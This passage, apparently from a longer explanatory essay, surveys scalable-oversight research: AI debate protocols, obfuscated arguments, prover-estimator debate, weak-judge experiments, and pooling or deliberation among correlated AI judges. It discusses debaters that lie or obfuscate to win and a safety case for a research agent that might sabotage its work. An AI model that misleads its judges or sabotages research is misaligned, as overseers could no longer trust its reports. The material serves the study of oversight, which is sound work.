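The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, a liar will usually lose to an honest opponent, and training should make both models honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds, and they ran a small one with handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which couldn't see the rest. One debater was honest, and the other had to commit to a wrong digit in advance. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits when given six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

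Every picture had a correct label. In the cottage quarrel, Alice might argue that the dog owner was in the wrong because she pulled out four days before the trip. Bob might argue that her friend was in the wrong for keeping money that wasn't the friend's. Neither has to say anything false, and with no lie to refute, the claim gives no reason to expect either side to win. The verdict will depend on which considerations matter more to the judge, or on which model argues better.

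Under the original rules, both models may give the same answer, and a model may say that the question can't be settled. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward that answer if the model can defend it against an opponent that disagrees. They warn that the balance is delicate, because debate is useless if "nobody can know" always wins. Many experiments remove both options by assigning the models opposite answers.

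If a judge must name a winner, the verdict does not show how uncertain the judge is. A judge with a credence of 0.55 that the dog owner was more to blame gives the same verdict as one with a credence of 0.99, and the winning model gets the same reward. If the judge instead reports the credence of 0.55, the debaters can split the reward 0.55 to 0.45.

Sharing the reward also makes gambling less attractive. Suppose the judge would give Alice's answer a probability of 0.4 if she argued honestly. If she uses a misleading argument, there is a 45% chance that it goes unnoticed and the judge ends at 0.55. Otherwise Bob exposes it and the judge drops to 0.1. If the judge just names the more probable side, Alice always loses by arguing honestly but wins 45% of the time with the misleading argument. If her reward is the judge's credence, she gets 0.40 by arguing honestly and an average of 0.45 × 0.55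 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.30 with the misleading argument. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score for this reason, although they aren't sure how to ask judges for one.

No outcome will ever be available to score the judge's credence against, so scoring can't reward the judge for stating it honestly. A credence of 0.55 is also ambiguous. Like the "50%" discussed earlier, it could mean that the judge is unsure or that the judge thinks blame is shared. The overseer can still ask for the credence after every statement, which Irving and colleagues propose as a check on whether the debate has converged. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the verdict may depend on who spoke last.

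Debate also treats some arguments unfairly, because a debater can win by refuting just one of an opponent's points. An argument about free buses might combine traffic figures from a dozen towns, and one of the figures could be wrong without changing the conclusion much. To address this, the 2018 proposal has debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

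### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more serious weakness, after experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents couldn't rebut simply and concisely. Such an "obfuscated argument" contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

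Barnes's example comes from number theory. Multiply two random primes with hundreds of digits each. A quick test shows that the product isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Bob knows this but can only guess which one is false, and Alice then divides the range he picks into ten again. After six rounds, his chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million. (Alice can't find the factor either, so she doesn't know where her own argument fails.)

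Something similar could happen with the free buses. Alice might present a traffic simulation with thousands of adjustments, and Bob might have good reasons to doubt the result but be unable to find the faulty adjustment. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw, a debater can win by obfuscating. But a judge who rejects every argument that is too long to check will also reject honest ones.

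The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so these versions lose the advantage of following only a single line of argument.

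### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to say how probable the subclaims are. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob states the probability of "yes". Alice earns a first reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
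2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the claim than the one Bob gave before, Alice gains if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses if she named the wrong one.
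5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the two return to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in an error late in the debate makes up for anything she lost earlier.

In the example of the large number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each of Alice's subclaims then gets a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0, as Bob said at the start. Suppose Alice picks a range and says 0.9 is too low. If someone could check that range immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have picked a range with no factor nine times in ten, and her lie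 would have gone undetected.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her in this way without much more computation than she uses. On average, Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth. But the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. Bob's workload also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, because each added subclaim doubles the possible combinations of true and false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. The researchers leave experiments with language models to future work.

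### The stability condition

An honest Alice needs protection too, because a dishonest Bob could shift every subclaim's probability by a small amount and so defeat a true conclusion at little cost. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors fall in whatever combination does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with a probability of at most

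ρ × ε.

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. The second row of the table adapts the paper's example, in which two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The last two rows apply the condition to a stipulated definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform most professionals in at least 36 of 40 occupations.

| Argument | What overturns it | Error per subclaim that is enough | ρ |
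| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 1 of the 10 is wrong | 0.10 | 10 |
| Most of 12 studies favour a drug, and 8 do | 2 of the 8 are wrong | 0.25 | 4 |
| At least 36 of 40 occupations, and the system manages all 40 | 5 of the 40 are wrong | 0.125 | 8 |
| At least 36 of 40 occupations, and the system manages exactly 36 | 1 of the 36 is wrong | 0.028 | 36 |

If every step of a debate with *d* rounds is ρ-stable, an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹. With three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but about 1 in 1.7 million when ρ is 36. If Alice is right only half the time, she can earn about half as much against a good Bob, so with a large ρ the difference in reward between honesty and lying is too small for training to detect.

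Vague questions can violate the condition because, in borderline cases, a small change to one subclaim reverses the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the condition natural for imprecise human judgements. They think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise parts. The protocol can't separate true from false conclusions that rest on unstable arguments, so Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument, even when she is right, though the guarantee against lying still holds.

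A vague argument can also meet the condition. Suppose the answer to the AGI question depends entirely on the subclaim that "AGI" means matching a typical office worker. An argument with one decisive subclaim has a ρ of 1, so it is very stable. But that subclaim may have no correct answer, and the judge of the last round will have to choose one. The result would then reflect the judge's definition and would not show that another was possible.

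The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a short story that the judge couldn't read and supported their answers with quotations. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the study's researchers, judges were better calibrated and significantly more accurate with debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found similar results with AI debaters, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters became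 more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate may therefore have helped partly by showing judges passages they couldn't look up.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the harder case. A proposer model solved a problem, and a critic read the solution and chose whether to agree with it, so neither had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong. Both then wrote two rounds of arguments, and a weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

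The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for how well a judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

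| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
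| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them. The first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not close the gap.

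Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. The study had only five pairs, and in each pair the conditions either both held or both failed, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone.

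Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the opening statements. This supports using an independent critic but is not much evidence for the original idea that a series of replies brings out the truth.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. This measurement requires questions with known answers. They suspect that a critic could also help with open-ended work, for instance by pointing out a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they didn't test this. An overseer could make the comparison for the free buses using towns that tried the policy, but for the quarrel, deciding which model was the better critic would first require choosing a moral standard.

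### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people may judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with human judges who held differing and often strong beliefs about COVID-19. The judges assessed claims about the disease with help from either a debate or a single AI adviser. The researchers took the claims from an existing collection, filtered them with a language model and then by hand, and kept 121 that were hard to assess. They also tested AI judges on claims about the climate. They concluded that debate helps judges assess controversial claims.

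These claims were controversial, but they had reference answers, because experts had checked the COVID-19 claims against scientific journal articles. The researchers could therefore count it as progress when a judge moved towards the expert label. A debate might also change the judge's mind in the cottage quarrel, but there is no label for checking whether the change was an improvement.

AI judges may respond differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigned AI judges a belief before the debate and instructed them to answer from that perspective and consider the belief in their verdict, though they could revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its assigned belief may have been unpersuaded by the arguments or may just have been following instructions, so the result might not apply to opinions that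 models acquire in training.

### Both debaters expect to win

An overseer could also ask the debaters how confident they are. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten leading models held simulated policy debates and stated their chance of winning before they saw any opposing argument. Their average answer was 73% against other models and 64% against copies of themselves.

In any debate with one winner, the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so they should average 50%. The models' answers therefore contradict each other, whoever deserves to win. As with the sure losses described earlier, the contradiction doesn't show which debater is more overconfident.

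The overconfidence was unrelated to a model's size or benchmark results, and models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others. Human college debaters in an earlier study gave a similar average of 65%, but their answers varied much more. All these figures measure confidence in winning, and a debater could expect to persuade the judge of something it doubts. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about any protocol that relies on the probabilities debaters state.

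### Measuring the advantage of truth

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this measure can give a high score to a scheme that provides no oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever the model said would be right equally often. That judge would also believe the model if it started to lie.

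They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

*p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29, and the model does better by arguing for the true answer. A judge who believes every argument gives 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero.

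A small test used 100 school mathematics problems, five versions of the arguing model, and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy, which in this test let the judge question the adviser, did worse than giving the judge no advice, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

Someone has to know the true answer to use this measure, both to tell the model which side to argue and to subtract the scores in the right order. In the quarrel, an overseer could still subtract the score for "her friend was in the wrong" from the score for "the dog owner was in the wrong". A result of 0.29 would mean that the first position is easier to defend before this judge, and swapping the labels would change the result to −0.29. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only when the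 true answer is known.

### What safety arguments assume about the judge

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research. The developer would have to show that training has made the agent good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate occasional errors.

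The second claim depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues assume that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. They limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding any that involve value judgements, and expect people to have less systematic bias on these questions. If an argument isn't stable in the sense above, the agent gives no answer, so the system remains safe but becomes less useful. They don't think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

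The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* doubts that better debate would remove the need to exclude values. People value different things, and a debater has to know what someone values to pick the arguments relevant to them. People can also be mistaken about what they want, or be manipulated into wanting it, and nobody has access to the judgement they would make under ideal conditions. In the quarrel, a model needs information about how much the judge cares about such excuses to determine whether the dog's illness deserves one sentence or most of the debate.

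Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what would justify a person in accepting a claim from a single model whose full argument they can't follow. The person repeatedly picks a detail to check, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. For example, an organiser could test the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. The scheme gives guarantees only if someone supplies, for each kind of check, upper limits on the chance that a false claim passes and the chance that the person makes a mistake.

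Suppose a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most 0.8, whatever the model says. The chance that it passes 14 checks is then at most 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. But if a true claim fails each check 2% of the time, because the person makes a mistake or the model answers badly, it passes all 14 with a probability of only 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%. More checks therefore reject more false claims but also more true ones. Zhang and colleagues have tested the approach only in simulations where a second model plays the person. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

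Their theory covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it can't be applied to the AGI question until someone defines AGI. The question about free buses may well have a true answer, and a person could check the traffic figures or the arithmetic in this way. But a claim about what would have happened can be false even when it rests on correct figures, and nobody knows how likely such checks are to expose it.

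## Combining several judgements into one

An overseer who can't check one model's claim about the free buses can ask several models and combine their answers. Pooling uses a fixed formula to turn several credences into one. In deliberation, the models share their answers and reasons with each other and revise them, with no separate judge.

### Averaging on two scales

Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to the claim that free buses would have cut the town's traffic by at least 5%. Linear pooling takes the average, which is 0.73.

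Geometric pooling averages the log odds instead. The odds of a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The three models have log odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. These average 1.15, which converts back to a probability of 0.76. Confident judges have more influence on this scale. If the third model's probability were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the linear average would rise from 0.73 to 0.76, but the geometric result would rise from 0.76 to 0.88.

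A third option is to multiply the average log odds by a factor above 1, which moves the result away from 0.5. Forecasters call this extremizing.

| Rule | Pooled log odds | Pooled probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the probabilities | | 0.73 |
| Average the log odds | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Multiply that average by 1.5 | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| Multiply it by 3, which adds up the three log odds | 3.45 | 0.97 |

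### When to push the result outwards

Pushing outwards makes sense when each judge has a different part of the evidence. Suppose the three models all started at 0.5 and then each read a different study. Each model's log odds then measure the strength of its study, and someone who had read all three studies could add them up to get 0.97. If the models had all read the same study and differed only through noise in how they read it, there would be no separate evidence to add, and 0.76 would be about right. The best factor therefore lies between 1, for fully shared evidence, and the number of judges, for fully separate evidence.

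Multiplying the log odds can also move the pooled probability in the wrong direction. The two engineers from the earlier example both started with a credence of 0.2 and found positive results in different towns. Each is now at 0.40, so both kinds of average give 0.40, but someone who had seen both studies would be at 0.64. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 lowers the pooled probability to 0.35, because the formula moves any probability below 0.5 closer to 0, even when the evidence has raised it from 0.2.

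Forecasters usually choose the factor for pushing a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1 by testing it on questions that have already resolved. The Good Judgment Project did this with human forecasters in a US government tournament in the 2010s, and its pooled forecasts improved. If a question has no answer key, nobody can check whether the factor suits it. A factor that worked for people may also be too large for language models, because the models have learned from much of the same text, so their evidence overlaps, and many are already overconfident.

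On the AGI question, the models may give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 because they define AGI differently. If so, they have no separate evidence to pool, and raising the combined probability to 0.85 would express more certainty than the question allows.

### Properties that no formula can combine

Each of the two averages has a flaw that the other avoids. With geometric pooling, the result can depend on how the overseer divides up the possible answers. Suppose the overseer offers three answers: traffic would have fallen by at least 5%, fallen by less, or not fallen. One model gives these 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.60, 0.04 and 0.36. Geometric pooling multiplies the two probabilities for each answer, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the large drop 0.71, although both models gave it 0.60. If the overseer had asked only whether traffic would have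 fallen by at least 5%, the pooled probability would have been 0.60.

Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, can give different results depending on whether new evidence arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose two models assign a claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5. A new study then produces a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Updating the average on this result gives 0.80. If each model updates first, their probabilities become 0.50 and 0.94, which average 0.72. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 in both cases.

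Theorems that Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed in 1986 rule out a formula that avoids both flaws. Consider questions with at least three possible answers. If the pooled probability of a claim depends only on the judges' probabilities for that claim, and a claim that all judges consider impossible stays impossible, the formula must be a weighted average. But the timing of new evidence affects a weighted average unless a single judge has all the weight.

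In a 2016 review, Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that the choice of pooling method should depend on what the judges know and what the pooling is for. They consider linear pooling defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. Geometric pooling suits judges who share the same information, and adding up the evidence suits judges with separate information.

Voting on verdicts has a similar problem. Suppose three judges agree that the dog owner was in the wrong only if she had firmly committed to the trip and her excuse was too weak.

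| | Firm commitment? | Excuse too weak? | In the wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all judges and all claims alike can always avoid this inconsistency. An overseer who asks for a verdict and the reasons must therefore choose whether to count votes on the verdict or on the reasons, and in this case that choice determines who was in the wrong.

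### Weighting judges by their record

If some judges are better than others, a weighted average can give the better ones more influence. The best-known method for setting the weights is Roger Cooke's, which he described in a 1991 book. The analyst asks experts questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. The experts answer with ranges, such as one they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. They get more weight if their ranges contain the true value about as often as they said (calibration) and if the ranges are narrow, but narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

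For example, suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for ten quantities. The first expert's ranges contain the truth nine times, as expected, and the second expert's only four times. If each of the second expert's ranges really had a 90% chance of containing the truth, a result this bad would happen about once in 7,000 attempts, so that expert gets almost no weight.

Estimating the weights takes many questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis, had three models settle prediction market questions from retrieved news. On 80 questions about elections, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence 91.3%, a difference of three questions. The thesis suggests giving each model more weight in the categories where it has done well, but warns against reading too much into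 past results.

For the question about free buses, an overseer could set the weights using results from towns that tried the policy. For the AGI question, the overseer could test how well each model predicts what AI systems can do, but this wouldn't show whose definition of AGI to use. Similarly, a judge who has been right about the facts of other quarrels may still be wrong about how far a sick dog excuses someone's behaviour.

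### Why more judges may add little

Averaging removes noise if the judges' errors are independent. If every judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

For independent judges, this would be σ²/*n*. A panel of *n* correlated judges is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6. However many judges the overseer adds, the panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ.

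| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula compares the variances of raw errors only if every judge's errors vary equally. The formula also doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote or account for bias that is the same on every question. If ten judges all overstate the effect of free buses by 0.1, so does their average, even if the rest of their errors are independent.

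When judges accept or reject answers, the overseer should measure the correlation between their verdicts separately for right and wrong answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that pooling the two groups makes accurate judges look highly correlated, because they all accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

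Studies often find high correlations between the errors of AI judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a different model helped more than adding a new prompt. Even so, the panel was more accurate than any of its members.

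Other panels gained less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families, mainly to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best judge on any dataset. The main answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so models that shared a defensible minority reading would also appear to share an error. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges that rated AI answers. Correlations that high limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. These seem to be correlations between the judges' scores rather than their errors, so the judges may agree partly because they are right.

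*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, using a panel instead of a single model will help less as models improve.

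Some of this overlap comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that a tempting wrong option attracts most models that don't know the answer, however different they are, so one should compare each pair's answers with those of the other models. This comparison matters less to an overseer who wants to know how far to trust a panel, because a panel that chooses the wrong option is wrong whatever the reason.

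A majority vote can lose correct answers when models make the same mistakes. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Can a cleverer crowd rule help?

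Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five rules for combining answers to yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. The rules were majority voting, trusting the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting them by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They asked each of five open models every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. None of the rules consistently beat single answers from one model. The models predicted each other's answers much better than they judged whether their own were right.

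The study is too small to rule out modest gains. It used 100 questions from each of three sets and 35 from a fourth. On one factual set, majority voting over repeated answers raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but the margin of error around the higher figure ran from 72% to 88%.

The 35 expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and pooled accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The paper interprets this as a systematic tendency to choose wrong answers. But the exam's makers had discarded questions that leading models could already answer, so shared mistakes were likely from the start. The paper also contradicts itself about these questions. The main text says the surprisingly popular rule pointed away from the correct answers, while an appendix says it produced large gains.

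Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. No choice was correct, so the agreement must have come from shared habits. Choosing a letter is very different from judging a quarrel, but the result shows that models can agree when none of them has evidence.

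On some tasks, agreement between models helps identify the correct answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one model produce 12 candidate answers to each problem, then used agreement with other models to choose which to keep. On seven benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, this was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than keeping the first model's most frequent answer. This is probably because wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be spread over many numbers, while correct answers are the same. On a yes/no question, though, all the models that are wrong give the same answer.

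Some evidence suggests that pooling also helps AI forecasts. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. Scores on ForecastBench don't show how much combining models contributes, because entrants may also search the web and see market prices.

### Voting or deliberating

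Deliberation could do better than voting alone, because a point found by one model can be passed to the others. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five copies of a small model. The copies voted either immediately or after exchanging answers for two, three or five rounds. The paper calls the exchange a debate, but there was no judge and no copy had to defend a side. The table shows the average accuracy on seven question sets.

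| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best average with discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The vote's advantage for Qwen came entirely from the two mathematics sets. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, while two rounds of discussion in which every model saw every answer scored 76%. On the other five sets, the same kind of discussion averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. For Llama, the vote was slightly ahead on those five as well.

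Choi and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why discussion adds so little. In their model, each copy's belief works like a tally. Suppose a copy's tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. The copy then sees five answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, and adds them to its tally. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the new tally is 9 to 6, which still gives 0.6. An individual copy's belief may rise or fall, but the average belief in the right answer stays the same however many rounds there are. This makes the belief a martingale, the property used in the earlier test for predictable changes of mind.

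The theorem assumes that a copy only counts the answers it sees, and that those who gave them are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. It therefore leaves out the main hope for deliberation, that good reasons persuade more often than bad ones. Real evidence for a true claim should, on average, raise belief in it, and the theorem shows what happens when discussion passes on no such evidence. Whether discussion passes on such evidence is a question for experiments. The measured accuracy of the individual copies was nearly flat from round to round.

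The researchers also tried preventing copies from changing a right answer, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. This requires an answer key, so they also tested a rule that doesn't, in which copies kept or adopted the majority's answer. That improved the discussion, but its average accuracy never exceeded that of a simple vote.

The thesis on market questions compared voting with deliberation on 1,189 resolved questions, using GPT-5 nano (which its tables label GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

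| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Deliberation, then a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by 1.01 percentage points, or 12 questions. The thesis calls this lead statistically significant but reports no test, and many of the questions were variants of the same market. If the three models' errors had been independent, the majority vote should have reached about 91%. But their error correlations averaged 0.60, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

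The thesis attributes the fall to 76% to "persuasive error propagation", in which a model that is confidently wrong persuades the others to abandon the right answer. Its own figures don't support this. After seeing the others' reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. These changes imply that each model was already 5 to 7 points less accurate in the first round, before it had seen any other model's answer, than when it worked alone. The first-round prompt was worded differently, which may explain some of the gap. The second-round prompt also told models to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake. The experiment therefore shows that this form of deliberation didn't help, but it doesn't show that it did much harm.

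Deliberation can also make a group more confident without making it right. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters exchanged credences in a single claim. Who could communicate with whom had little effect on a group's final credences, and some models came to agree confidently on false claims. The paper suggests testing a pair of models on known falsehoods before using them in a group.

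### What disagreement can reveal

The most useful result in the thesis may be that agreement between models predicted accuracy. When the three models voted independently, they were right 88% of the time if all agreed, while a two-to-one majority was right only 58% of the time. Unanimous answers with above-median average confidence were right 97.9% of the time. These made up 47% of all the questions, so an overseer could have accepted those answers and sent the rest to people. The confidence cutoff came from the same questions, though, so accuracy could be lower on new ones.

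Agreement still doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Of the majority vote's 203 errors, 114 were unanimous, and no way of counting the votes could have corrected those. In one case, the models had to say whether the first US budget reconciliation law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. All three worked out from the sources that the cuts would probably exceed that figure. The bill had become law, but no source confirmed this, so they answered "no".

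When a question has no known answer, the overseer can see whether the models disagree, but not how often they are wrong when they all agree. For the question about free buses, figures from towns that tried the policy would be a reasonable guide. On the other two questions, the models may disagree without any of them being wrong.

### Deliberating over everyday quarrels

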